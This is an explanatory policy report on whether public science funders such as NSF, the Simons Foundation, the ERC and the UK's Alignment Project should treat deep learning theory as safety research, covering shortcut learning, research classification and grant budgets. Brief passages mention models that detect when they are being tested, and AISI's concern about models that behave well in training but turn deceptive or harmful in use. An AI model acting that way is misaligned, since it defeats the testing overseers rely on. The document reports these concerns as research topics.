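# Should public science funders treat basic deep learning theory as safety research?

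## What is basic deep learning theory, and what would it mean to call it safety research?

Deep learning is the method behind nearly all current AI, from image classifiers to chatbots. Developers fit a very large mathematical function, called a neural network, to examples. Deep learning theory ("learning theory" for short) is the mathematical and experimental work that explains or predicts how neural networks train, what they represent and how they perform. Most public money for it comes from general science funders such as the US National Science Foundation and the European Research Council. In recent years governments and philanthropies have set up separate programs for AI safety, meaning research to keep AI systems from causing harm. Whether learning theory belongs in those programs depends partly on facts about neural networks and partly on what a funder means by "safety research".

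### How a network learns, and what the data leave open

A deep learning system has four ingredients, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list them: an architecture, data, a task and a learning rule. The architecture is the form of the function, which contains adjustable numbers, the parameters or weights, often billions of them. The data are the examples, say photographs with the right label attached. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that is high when the network's answers are far from the right ones and low when they are close. The learning rule then changes all the parameters a little, over and over, in whatever direction lowers the loss:

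$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. The gradient, $\nabla L$, points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so subtracting it moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it fastest. The developers' intentions affect training only through the examples and the loss, which usually leave much of what they intended unspecified.

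Suppose a network is trained to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Its inputs are two measurements of each photograph. Shape, $s$, is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Background, $g$, is +3 for grass and −3 for sand, a stronger signal because it fills more of the picture. The network computes $a \cdot s + b \cdot g$ and should output +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Any weights with $a + 3b = 1$ get every training photograph exactly right, so the loss is zero. Setting $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ uses only shape, setting $a = 0$ and $b = 1/3$ uses only background, and infinitely many other solutions mix the two.

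Starting from $a = b = 0$ with the usual squared-error loss, training reaches the solution $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$. Each update moves $b$ three times as far as $a$ because the background signal is three times as large. Background therefore supplies nine tenths of the classifier's output on the training photographs. For a cow on a beach, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which means "camel". Training on more photographs of cows on grass wouldn't help, because the loss is already zero and the weights wouldn't change.

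Three terms that recur in the debate describe parts of this example. *Generalization* is how a trained model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. *Inductive bias* is the tendency of a training method to pick some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. In this example, the method favors the stronger signal. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs in training and those the model receives in use, such as the beach. Inductive bias depends on the details of the method, sometimes on very small ones. If the same training starts at $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the weights never move from the shape-only solution.

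Real networks behave in much the same way. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a plain three-layer network trained to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have sorted them by at least three rules: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. It did very well on new pictures with the same placement, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between placement and category, because it had learned location. They add that a convolutional network, which treats all parts of an image alike, could not have taken this shortcut. Choosing that architecture before training would therefore have ruled out a wrong rule that the data allowed.

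Training on far more data has not made the problem go away. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticizes the standard tests for large vision-language models, which take in both images and text, for not checking whether the models rely on backgrounds and other incidental features. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model on pictures that kept an object's usual surroundings but not the object, and the model reported the object anyway in 56 to 65 percent of cases. The researchers built those pictures to provoke the error, so the figure doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use. They cut the rate to between 12 and 23 percent with a retraining method that didn't depend on a general theory of why such shortcuts form, though it does require somebody to notice the shortcut first.

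### What learning theorists study

Much of learning theory is about optimization, which means explaining why small downhill steps reach a good solution when the loss of a deep network has a complicated shape with many places to get stuck. Another part is about generalization, which means explaining why training settles on one function out of the enormous number that fit the data, and how that function will behave on new inputs. Work on training dynamics follows the order in which a network picks up patterns. The three-to-one calculation above is a small example. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) recounts how theorists found that deep linear networks, simplified networks whose training they can analyze exactly, learn stronger patterns in the data first and retain them better. Theorists also study scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's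 error from its size, its data and its training compute.

Mechanistic interpretability is a neighboring field that takes a trained network apart to see how it works. An interpretability researcher studying the cow classifier would look for the components that respond to grass and trace how they affect its answer. A learning theorist would ask why training produced a grass detector, and which change to the data, the architecture or the starting weights would have produced a shape detector instead. Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology and learning theory to physics. The two fields overlap, because some interpretability researchers also study how mechanisms form during training, which is learning theory by the definition used here.

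Testing a finished model doesn't require looking inside it. For example, a tester can show an image classifier photos of cows on beaches and count its mistakes. This is relatively cheap, it works on any model, and nearly every developer does some of it. But the tester has to think of trying beaches. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which lead writers produced from a conference of more than 100 researchers and officials, reports that laboratory tests still predict worst-case real-world behavior poorly. Some models can now also detect when they are being tested, which makes a good result harder to trust. Testing therefore leaves a gap, though these problems don't show that theory would do better.

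### Alignment and capabilities

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including in new situations. Definitions differ in how much they emphasize behavior, and the difference matters for theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want a system that is "trying to do what a human wants it to do". Casper and Mindermann include behavior, goals and values in their glossary definition, and note that the current emphasis tends to be on behavior. Thorough testing can do much to establish alignment if alignment is mostly a matter of behavior in foreseeable situations. But if it depends on what the system is trying to do, good behavior on familiar inputs is weak evidence, just as the photographs of cows on grass could not show whether the classifier used shape.

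Capabilities are what an AI system can do and how cheaply developers can make it do it. They are hard to separate from alignment. For example, a classifier that recognizes cows on beaches does what its developers intended, but it is also a better classifier. Casper and Mindermann define safety research as work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and the word "merely" leaves room for research that does both. Their definition includes alignment, as well as assessing risks, monitoring systems in use and preparing society for failures.

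### Why "basic" and "safety" do not compete

Governments count their research spending by a common rulebook, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. It defines three types of research and development:

- **Basic research** is theory or experiment done mainly to learn what underlies the things people observe, "without any particular application or use in view".
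- **Applied research** also seeks new knowledge through original work, but with effort "directed primarily towards a specific, practical aim or objective".
- **Experimental development** builds systematically on research and practical experience, and adds to that knowledge, in order to make new products or processes or improve existing ones.

The manual's example of basic research in computing is work on the properties of general algorithms for handling large amounts of real-time data. Finding ways to reduce spam is applied research. By the same logic, a proof about which solutions gradient updates tend to reach is basic research. Applied research might use that proof to repair a real classifier, such as the pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues describe. The detector had learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, using clues such as a metal token on the scan.

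The expected use of the results determines the type of research, so "basic" describes the motive for the work rather than its subject or difficulty. The manual also divides basic research into two kinds. Pure basic research seeks knowledge for its own sake. Oriented basic research is expected to supply a broad base of knowledge for solving recognized or expected problems, such as research toward energy saving with no specific use in view. When a theorist wants to know how networks generalize, and the agency paying for the work hopes the answer will help with alignment, the research fits the second description well.

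Research statistics record purpose separately from content. The OECD recommends sorting government research budgets by the funder's primary objective. If a defense ministry pays for fuel cells to power remote military posts, the content is energy research but the objective is defense. These budget figures do not separate basic from applied work. The standard list of objectives includes health, energy, defense and the "general advancement of knowledge", but has no entry for AI safety. A learning theory grant from a general science agency would most naturally fall under the advancement of knowledge, whatever its eventual effect on safety.

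One project can be basic by motive and safety research by purpose. In *Pasteur's Quadrant*, Stokes argued against the division between basic and applied science that had shaped American science policy since the Second World War. His model case was Louis Pasteur, whose studies were inspired by practical use and laid the foundations of microbiology. According to *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, Stokes did not recommend that governments favor work with both motives. Knowing that a project can be both basic and safety research doesn't settle where its funding should come from.

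### Counting, admitting, paying

Here, a funder gives a project a safety label if it counts the project as safety research, admits it to a safety call (a competition for safety grants), or pays for it from a safety budget. These three actions have very different consequences. Suppose an agency spends €10 million a year on safety grants and €5 million on learning theory from its general science program.

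Suppose the agency starts to count theory in its safety statistics without changing anyone's funding. It now reports €15 million of safety research, and a legislator could easily conclude that the field had grown by half. The OECD allows countries to record a secondary objective alongside the primary one. This would let the agency show the overlap, but the OECD warns that comparisons between objectives may then mislead.

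Admitting theorists to safety calls changes who may apply but leaves the total at €10 million. Theorists get a share only if reviewers score their proposals above others, so a call whose criteria favor results within two years might fund none of them. If some do win, they displace safety applicants who would otherwise have narrowly made the funding cutoff.

Paying for theory from the safety budget moves the €5 million bill out of the general science program. If the safety budget stays at €10 million, funding for everything else in it, including testing and interpretability, falls by half to €5 million. The general science program can spend its freed €5 million on something else, perhaps chemistry, and the theorists receive no more than they would have otherwise. An agency can avoid the cut to other safety research by raising the safety budget by €5 million, but whoever supplies the increase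 then bears the cost.

These decisions need different amounts of evidence. A funder needs little more than a defensible definition to count theory as safety research. Paying for theory out of a fixed safety budget makes sense only if a euro spent on theory improves safety more than the same euro spent on the work it displaces. There are three main positions on whether it does.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see learning theory as a prerequisite for alignment, because developers align models largely by shaping their training data and cannot know what a model has learned from that data without understanding generalization. The opposing view is that theory mainly accelerates capabilities, because people who understand training can build stronger models for less money. Funders would then be spending safety money on a capability side effect, an increase in AI capabilities caused by research funded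 for another purpose. A third view is that theory has little effect on either alignment or capabilities, because engineers build and align models by trial and error. Even Simon and colleagues, who expect theory to become useful, describe most of today's practice this way.

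## How do the NSF, the Simons Foundation and the ERC pay for learning theory?

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research in most of the sciences with money from Congress, and the European Research Council (ERC) does a similar job for the European Union. The Simons Foundation is a private philanthropy in New York, so the question of what public funders should do applies to it only where it shares costs with NSF. All three fund learning theory as mathematics or basic science. When they mention safety as a reason, they present it as one expected benefit among several.

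### NSF's competitions for theory

Learning theorists can apply to NSF's standing programs. The general mathematics call for 2026, *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs (MPS MathSci)*, covers statistics, probability, applied mathematics and other areas. Proposals about neural networks compete there with proposals from across mathematics. Since 2020, NSF has also held competitions specifically for deep learning theory.

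NSF and the Simons Foundation began their joint funding in January 2020 with the Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning (MoDL). In the call for proposals, NSF (2020) offered $10 million for two five-year projects and expected Simons to add up to $10 million. Each winning team got $10 million, half from each funder. Applicants had to prepare half of their budget under NSF's rules and half under the foundation's. They submitted their proposals to NSF, and those it recommended then resubmitted them to Simons. Every team had to include mathematicians, statisticians, electrical engineers and theoretical computer scientists.

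Peter Bartlett at Berkeley led one of the winning teams. According to the Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning*, his team set out to study three hypotheses: that surplus parameters make networks easier to train, that the inductive bias of training lets a network generalize well even when it fits its training data exactly, and that depth lets a network build complicated functions out of simple ones. René Vidal at Johns Hopkins led the THEORINET team, which aimed to explain why current networks succeed, find their pitfalls and design new ones with guarantees of robustness and interpretability.

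NSF ran the next competition, SCALE MoDL, without Simons. In May 2024 it opened a broader one, *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or MFAI, with deadlines in October of 2024, 2025 and 2026. NSF expected to spend up to $8.5 million per round on up to 15 three-year projects. If it funded all 15, they would average about $190,000 a year each, roughly a tenth of what a MoDL team could spend.

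These are small programs by NSF's standards. NSF spent about $636 million on AI in fiscal 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its 2026 budget request, and one round of MFAI is a little over 1 percent of that. The comparison is rough, because the standing programs also pay for some learning theory and MFAI also covers methods other than deep learning. By comparison, NSF, Capital One and Intel together put $100 million into five AI institutes and a central hub, with topics such as mental health, materials and drug development.

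### Performance and reliability in the same paragraph

The MoDL call invited mathematicians to help with "critical issues, such as the interpretability, reliability, stability, validation, and fairness of algorithms". Most of these issues would also fit in a call for safety research. The call also predicted enormous economic effects, and the emphasis shifted further toward performance when NSF announced the winners. Juan Meza, who directed the agency's Division of Mathematical Sciences, said that once researchers understand the limits of the networks, "we can push them to the next level." The same theorem about a network's limits could well serve both Meza's aim of extending them and a safety researcher's aim of ensuring that nobody relies on the network beyond them.

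In *Stimulating Collaborative Advances Leveraging Expertise in the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations*, the NSF justified SCALE MoDL mostly by arguing that poor theoretical understanding keeps many people from using deep learning, and that better understanding should help overcome its limitations and widen its uses. It mentioned privacy, fairness and adversarial learning (the study of inputs altered to fool a network) only as possible topics.

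MFAI has the strongest statements in both directions. On performance, NSF warned that gaps in the foundations "will soon limit advances in machine learning" and that more computing power and experiments were unlikely to be enough to close them. That forecast doesn't look good so far. In September 2026 Michael Douglas of Harvard, who works on a mathematical theory of how AI systems reason, wrote that these systems had moved into research-level mathematics over the past year, according to the program for the Simons Foundation's theory meeting, *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation*. Theory may have contributed to that progress, but there was no sign of the limit NSF had predicted.

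NSF wrote that worries about what AI may do to people and society "can only be addressed" through progress in AI's mathematical foundations. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hold a similar view, that alignment requires learning theory, but NSF's claim is broader because it covers social consequences of every kind. The word "only" is hard to defend, since the researchers who retrained a vision model to stop it from reporting absent objects removed most of the errors without a general theory.

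The argument about risk also has little visible effect on what applicants must do. In its program description, NSF asks them to attack at least one key technical obstacle, explain what is new in their mathematics, and bring together people with complementary skills. It doesn't ask how their results would help safety. NSF had a separate program for safety, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

One grant from the first MFAI round shows how easily a single result can serve both aims. Jelena Diakonikolas at the University of Wisconsin–Madison received $200,000, for September 2025 to August 2028, as that university's part of a joint project. In the abstract, in NSF's *Mathematical Frontiers of Generative AI*, the researchers promise to "advance the capabilities of AI models" so that the models can draw conclusions in situations for which there is no training data, and to help keep the United States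 ahead in AI. The cow on the beach is an example of such a situation, so a safety funder could pay for the same work as research on distribution shift, with only the abstract changed.

A project's stated purpose is poor evidence of whether its theorems will do more for alignment or for capabilities. Applicants and program officers write these statements to persuade reviewers, superiors and legislators, so the statements are decent evidence of what the writers expected to be persuasive. In both 2020 and 2025, that included American competitiveness.

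### After the last deadline

Applicants who met MFAI's final deadline of 9 October 2026 now depend on a budget that Congress hasn't passed. The Wisconsin grant began about eleven months after its deadline. On the same timetable, NSF would pay the latest winners out of fiscal year 2027, which runs to the end of September 2027. The federal grants portal archived its listing, NSF's *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (MFAI)* (2024), on 8 November, and the listing names no successor.

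The proposals for fiscal 2027 are far apart. The president asked for $4 billion for NSF, down from about $8.75 billion, according to *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies. The American Institute of Physics reports that the request would cut NSF's mathematical and physical sciences division by 67 percent and its computing division by 63 percent. Most learning theory belongs in these two divisions. Under the request, NSF would make 2,100 research grants, compared with 5,800 in 2025. In May the House Appropriations Committee approved $7 billion, a cut of 20 percent, as O'Toole reported in *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*. In November Senate appropriators released a draft that gives NSF a modest increase, according to McKenzie's *Senate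 Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026). The current stopgap funding runs out on 11 December.

Fiscal 2026 suggests that even a generous NSF budget may not reach theorists. Congress largely rejected the president's proposed cuts for that year, and NSF's total fell by just 3 percent. But Mervis, in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, found that the agency was trimming hundreds of basic science programs by 20 to 30 percent or more. Program managers in one unit of the mathematical and physical sciences directorate learned from an internal memo in mid-June that their budget had shrunk by 30 percent, from about $260 million the year before. NSF gave no public explanation, but Mervis's unnamed sources suspected that the agency wanted the money for the X-Labs, a new $1.5 billion initiative to turn discoveries into products. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted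 $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes an October New York Times report that NSF had held back $1.4 billion over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget.

Widder (2026), in *TIP Was Sold as an Addition*, found that NSF's research account was the same size in 2024 and 2026, but the six traditional research directorates lost 16 percent of their money while the technology directorate gained 46 percent. Social science, biology, geoscience and engineering lost between 17 and 40 percent each, so the other two directorates, computing and the mathematical and physical sciences, must together have lost less than 16 percent. Both still lost more than 5 percent, the most Congress had said any directorate should lose.

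AI has fared better than most subjects in the administration's plans. For 2026 the administration wanted deep cuts at NSF but a small increase for AI, to $655 million, including a rise from $73 million to $90 million for AI in the mathematical and physical sciences. For 2027 it proposed to cut NSF's basic AI research by 32 percent, as Scientific American reported, compared with 55 percent for the agency as a whole. It also planned to increase applied AI research at the defense and energy departments. So a subject's name can protect its budget, at least in a request. Whether the label "AI safety" would protect learning theory better than "AI" does is a guess about politics, and so far the administration has mainly protected applied work.

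How NSF selects projects is also in dispute. In September 2026 the House passed a stopgap bill that pauses a plan to give appointed officials control over science grants (Kovac, *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*). Under that plan, a project's label would matter more than it does now, because an official who isn't an expert in the field would have little else to judge it by.

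### Simons on its own

In 2025 the Simons Foundation started a theory program much closer to physics, the Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, led by Surya Ganguli of Stanford. The foundation gives such collaborations up to $2 million a year for four years and may extend them for three more, so this one could receive up to $8 million, or $14 million with the extension. The foundation looks for groups of outstanding researchers and topics of "fundamental scientific importance". OneNeuro's *Four Johns Hopkins scholars selected for Simons Foundation collaborations* (2025) adds that a significant new development should have opened up a novel area in an established field, as deep learning clearly has.

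Ganguli's team wants to study AI as a complex physical system, much as physicists study a magnet or a gas, and to find out how the structure of the data, the learning process and the architecture together produce abilities such as reasoning. The reason given in the announcement is mostly curiosity. People use AI tools every day, Ganguli said, and "we still fundamentally don't understand what they're doing under the hood". The words "safety" and "alignment" appear in neither the announcement nor the program of the collaboration's September 2026 meeting. The aim stated in the program is a deeper understanding that leads to "better, more efficient, and more robust AI".

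Several talks at that meeting still covered topics that matter to alignment researchers. Yasaman Bahri spoke about how inductive biases help networks learn useful internal representations, and how the shape of those representations affects generalization. Andrew Saxe asked whether reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices and earns rewards, creates new abilities or only strengthens existing ones. A safety tester would learn from the answer whether it is enough to check a model before that stage. A company would learn how to divide its computing budget between stages, and Saxe presented the question partly in those terms. Cengiz Pehlevan spoke about making training cheaper and more predictable, and his abstract cites the adoption of these ideas in industry.

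As a private foundation, Simons does not have to decide whether learning theory counts as safety research. Nobody requires it to report how much it spends on safety, and it has no safety budget from which theory could take money. NSF's position is different because it holds grant competitions for both theory and safety.

### The ERC, which has no themes

The ERC plans to award about 1,060 grants worth about €2.7 billion in its main competitions for 2027. Its work programme for that year makes excellence "the sole criterion of evaluation" (ERC, 2026). Applicants state which panel of outside experts they would like to judge their proposal. The panel first reads a short version together with the applicant's record, then invites up to 44 applicants to an interview and reads the full proposals. It asks whether the scientific questions are important, the aims ambitious and the approach convincing,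 and whether the applicant can carry it out, but it does not ask about effects on society.

The ERC doesn't use its budget to favor particular subjects either. In most of its competitions, it divides the money among the panels in proportion to what their applicants request. If twice as many learning theorists applied next year, the panels they chose would get more money without anyone deciding to prioritize theory. The law behind the EU's previous research program, under which many of the existing theory grants began, describes this as working "on a 'bottom-up' basis without predetermined priorities" (*EXCELLENT SCIENCE*, in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects).

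The ERC therefore works out what it has funded after the fact. ERC's *Frontier research for Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a study of its AI grants that it published in 2024. The study covers 1,048 projects from 2007 to 2022, about 7 percent of all ERC projects in those years, at a total cost of just over €2 billion. AI's share rose to nearly 15 percent in 2021. The analysts included projects that develop AI, apply it or study its effects on society. They also matched projects to policy areas, and era.gv.at's *New report highlights ERC funding on AI research* (2024) lists 238 for health and 219 for the transition to a green economy. Under this classification, a proof about gradient descent counts as developing AI, and so does a new method that just works better.

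One of the ERC's theory grants went to Guido Montúfar at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig. It was a Starting Grant, which the ERC gives to early-career researchers, and was worth €1.5 million (Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, 2018). By the end of 2023 his team had published more than 50 articles. Some describe which solutions gradient descent tends to reach, depending on the length of training and the initial parameters. Others describe how a network splits a problem into components and learns them at different rates. Both sets of results cover, in more general terms, what happened to the cow classifier.

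The reasons given for Montúfar's project changed while it ran. The original abstract, which CORDIS lists as the project's objective, says that theory would make deep learning "more widely applicable" and that the project might "vastly streamline the progress of Deep Learning into new frontiers", but it doesn't mention safety. CORDIS's *Deep Learning Theory*, the final report, says that a mathematical theory is critical to making these methods "more broadly applicable, efficient, interpretable, safe, and reliable". The research topics had stayed much the same, so it had probably just become normal between 2017 and 2023 to mention safety when justifying deep learning theory.

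Another Starting Grant, THUNDEEP, went to a group in Rehovot, Israel, and ran until July 2025. (The 2027 competition caps these grants at €1.5 million, before extra funding for special costs.) The researchers divided a network's errors into three parts: those from imperfect training, those from having a limited set of examples, and those from an architecture that can't represent the right function. In the proposal, on CORDIS, they called the gap between theory and practice a "significant risk" to the long-term health of the field. According to the final report, CORDIS's *A Theory for Understanding, Designing, and Training Deep Learning Systems*, they gained a much better understanding of how depth and width affect what a network can compute, and of how networks generalize. They also found algorithms that reconstruct training data from a finished network, which the report lists as a practical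 result. This also matters for privacy, because anyone who publishes a network may be publishing some of its training data.

Other ERC theorists gave similar reasons. CORDIS describes one earlier project that aimed to bring deep learning to new domains, and another that planned to use the mathematics of dynamical systems to replace trial-and-error design and cut the time and memory that algorithms need. If these four projects are typical, ERC theorists have justified their work mainly by new applications and efficiency, and added safety only later.

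Safety is more prominent in some recent grants for work on language models. The Control-LM project in Haifa, a Starting Grant from the 2024 competition, aims to uncover the internal mechanisms of language models and control their behavior in an "efficient, interpretable, and safe manner", according to CORDIS's *Interpreting and controlling large language models*. The abstract describes the "alignment steps" in a model's training as a source of problems that the researchers want to repair. Most of the project is interpretability research. One of its four objectives is to find out how training shapes the mechanisms inside a model, which is a question for learning theory.

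Michael Hahn in Saarbrücken has €1.5 million for a project called *Foundations for Reliable Language Model Reasoning via Inductive Biases*. According to the Saarland Informatics Campus, Hahn hopes to make language models "more reliable and cost-effective" and so help make AI trustworthy. Lucie Flek in Bonn won a Starting Grant that touches on AI systems that put emotional pressure on people, and the Lamarr Institute's *ERC Starting Grant for Lamarr-Chair Lucie Flek* connects the work with her research on AI safety. These researchers won their grants in the same competition as the pure theorists, and the rules gave them no extra points for safety.

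### A safety label at a funder without safety money

The ERC could easily count theory as safety research, because it already does something similar. In March 2026 it published a report on 238 of its projects that use AI in health, worth €450 million, and explained how such research can help to make medical AI "safe, trustworthy and aligned with emerging EU rules" (ERC, 2026). ("Aligned" here means compliant with the law.) The panels had chosen the projects long before, so the report didn't change anyone's funding. An analyst could go through the theory grants in the same way, but the total would depend a good deal on which documents the analyst used. For example, Montúfar's project would probably count as safety research if judged by its final report, but not if judged by its original abstract.

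A published count might still influence later applicants. If researchers thought the ERC favored safety, many would add a sentence about it to their proposals, and the count would rise without any change in the research.

The ERC has no safety call to which it could admit theorists. The EU could create one, or tell the ERC's panels to give credit for safety, but either step would end the rule that excellence alone decides. Lawmakers will soon have a chance to rewrite the rules, since the 2027 work programme is the last under the EU's current research framework. It isn't clear why they would make this change at the ERC, when a separate safety program, like the UK's Alignment Project, can set its own themes without affecting those of other programs.

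A safety funder outside the ERC could pay for theory without changing how the ERC judges proposals. ERC panels sometimes give their top score to proposals that the ERC can't afford to fund. Under the 2027 rules, a member state can transfer some of its own EU funds to support such proposals from institutions in that country. The safety funder could copy this arrangement but choose by subject instead of by country. Once the panels finished, it would pay for the top-scoring theory proposals that bear on alignment and that the ERC had turned down for lack of money. It would get expert review almost for free, and its money would be less likely to replace a grant that the theorists would have received anyway, because the ERC had already declined to pay.

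## Which programmes pay for safety research, and do they admit learning theory?

Safety funders outside the ERC already pay for some learning theory, but their requirements are very different. NSF's safety program asked applicants to name a complete system and show how to establish that it was safe. Two years later, the British government asked only for a good question about how training shapes behavior.

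### NSF's demand for a safe system

NSF ran the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023 and 2024 with two private partners, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). According to the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to spend $10 million each year, enough for five projects of up to $800,000 and four of up to $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, a quarter of the planned two-year total, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

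A learning-enabled system is any system with a component trained on data, such as a driverless tractor that uses the cow classifier to decide when to brake. NSF asked applicants to state in plain English what safety means "end-to-end", which here means for the whole tractor and not just the classifier. They could define it mathematically, with error bounds, or through measurements, for example that the tractor hits a cow in fewer than one in a million encounters. They had to explain why this safety property is critical and list the conditions under which it holds, such as daylight and dry ground. They also had to propose a technique for checking how far the tractor has the property, and validate that technique through simulations, prototypes and work with real systems. NSF returned proposals for the larger grants without review if they had no plan for experiments on an actual system.

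Most learning theory doesn't meet these demands in its usual form. A theorem about which solution gradient descent reaches covers one component of a system, often in simplified form, so the theorist would need partners who build systems such as tractors. But NSF did want proposals to advance "general theories, principles, and methodologies", and its examples of safety included "safe generalization in unseen domains", which is close to what many learning theorists study.

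NSF would not fund research on protecting systems from adversaries, or research on learning systems that didn't also focus on their safety. It also excluded proposals that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on standard measures, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

Suppose a researcher invents a training method that halves the cow classifier's mistakes on ordinary photographs. The tractor will hit fewer cows, but only because the classifier is more accurate in general, so NSF would have rejected the proposal. Now suppose a theorist notices that training favors the stronger signal, and suggests dimming the background before training so that its signal falls from 3 to 1/3. Training then settles on $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$. For a cow on a beach, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which means "cow". Accuracy on the ordinary photographs was perfect before the change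 and still is, so the gain in safety can't be a side effect of better accuracy there. The exclusion would not have ruled out this proposal, though the theorist would still have needed the tractor to qualify for funding.

The exclusion is narrower than it may look. NSF considered where a project's safety gain came from, not whether the work would also make AI more capable. A project with a direct safety benefit was therefore eligible even if it had a large capability side effect. A classifier that recognizes cows on any background, for example, is also a better product that its manufacturer could sell in more countries. NSF excluded ordinary performance research with a paragraph about safety added. That exclusion is still worthwhile because applicants can easily add such a paragraph.

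NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects from the first round. Judging by their titles and short summaries, five are about designing controllers or learning agents with safety guarantees, including for power grids. Three teams test or verify finished systems. One of them, at the University of Virginia, looks for rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails. Two more teams develop ways to notice unusual inputs or unsafe actions while a system is running. The remaining project, *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety* at Harvard, aims to find mathematically rigorous ways to deploy systems like ChatGPT.

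Judging by their titles and summaries, none of the 11 projects is about learning theory. Four of the titles contain the word "foundations", "theories" or "theoretical", but none of the summaries mentions explaining why training produces one solution and not another. The theory in these projects is mostly about guarantees, such as bounds on what a learning controller can do, whatever it has learned. Each summary is only two sentences long, so some of the teams may well have done learning theory that isn't mentioned. The last deadline passed in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

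### What the British government wants from theorists

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and funded 60 of them, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is about one in 13 of the original applications. The average grant was £450,000.

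UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two challenges, and a project had to address one of them. The first is to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them. The second is to design systems that don't attempt them. Learning theory is relevant to the second because training largely determines what a system attempts. AISI arranged its detailed questions by academic discipline, including learning theory, to attract researchers who had never worked on alignment.

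UK AISI's *Learning Theory* begins its list of questions with training dynamics, generalization and inductive bias. AISI starts from the same problem as the cow example, but worries most about a model that behaves well throughout training and then pursues harmful goals in use. It therefore asks which architectures and optimizers (the rules for updating the parameters) make a model more likely to be helpful or deceptive. It also asks how fast a model loses its safety constraints when developers train it further, and whether anyone can prove an upper limit on that rate.

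Several questions come from singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics that links what a model learns to the geometry of its loss function. One of its measurements, the local learning coefficient, roughly describes how complex a solution is, based on how freely the parameters can move around the solution without raising the loss much. (In the cow classifier, they can move anywhere along the line $a + 3b = 1$ without raising the loss.) AISI asks whether developers could predict a sudden change in a model's honesty or abilities by tracking this number during training. If so, they might be able to intervene before training ends.

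Other questions on the list have no obvious connection with harmful behavior. AISI asks why certain batch sizes and learning rates work better than others, and how models stay accurate when their weights are stored at very low precision, which makes them cheaper to run. It says it wants either reasonable assurance that such gaps in knowledge are harmless or a good theoretical understanding of them. This is a fair reason, since a theory of training that leaves out what developers do may give wrong predictions about real models, but the same reason would justify studying almost any question about deep learning.

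AISI also asks what changes the exponents in scaling laws. In its simplest form, a scaling law for computing power looks like this:

$$L = k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, $C$ is the amount of computation in training, $k$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is the scaling exponent. To halve the loss, a developer must multiply the computation by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is about a million for an exponent of 0.05 and about 104,000 for an exponent of 0.06. Real scaling laws usually include a floor below which the loss can't fall, but a small increase in the exponent would still cut the computation needed for a given improvement by about nine tenths. Learning how to raise the exponent would therefore be a major advance in capabilities, and a safety researcher would want the same knowledge to forecast what the next model will be able to do.

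### Five criteria, none about capabilities

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for reviewers: whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team and the resources it asked for were likely to deliver. Applicants had to meet all five, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). None of the five explicitly covers capability side effects, although the questions on scaling raise that issue. AISI had no preference between theoretical and empirical work, or between quick results and long-term ones.

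None of the five criteria covers whether the research might also advance AI capabilities. Under feasibility, reviewers were supposed to consider "potential risks and mitigation strategies", but as part of judging whether the plan was technically and logistically realistic. Under actionability, they considered how the research fit the needs of industry or regulators for safe development, which could even favor results that companies can use quickly. Individual funders in the coalition could add their own scoring, so one may have asked about capabilities without saying so publicly.

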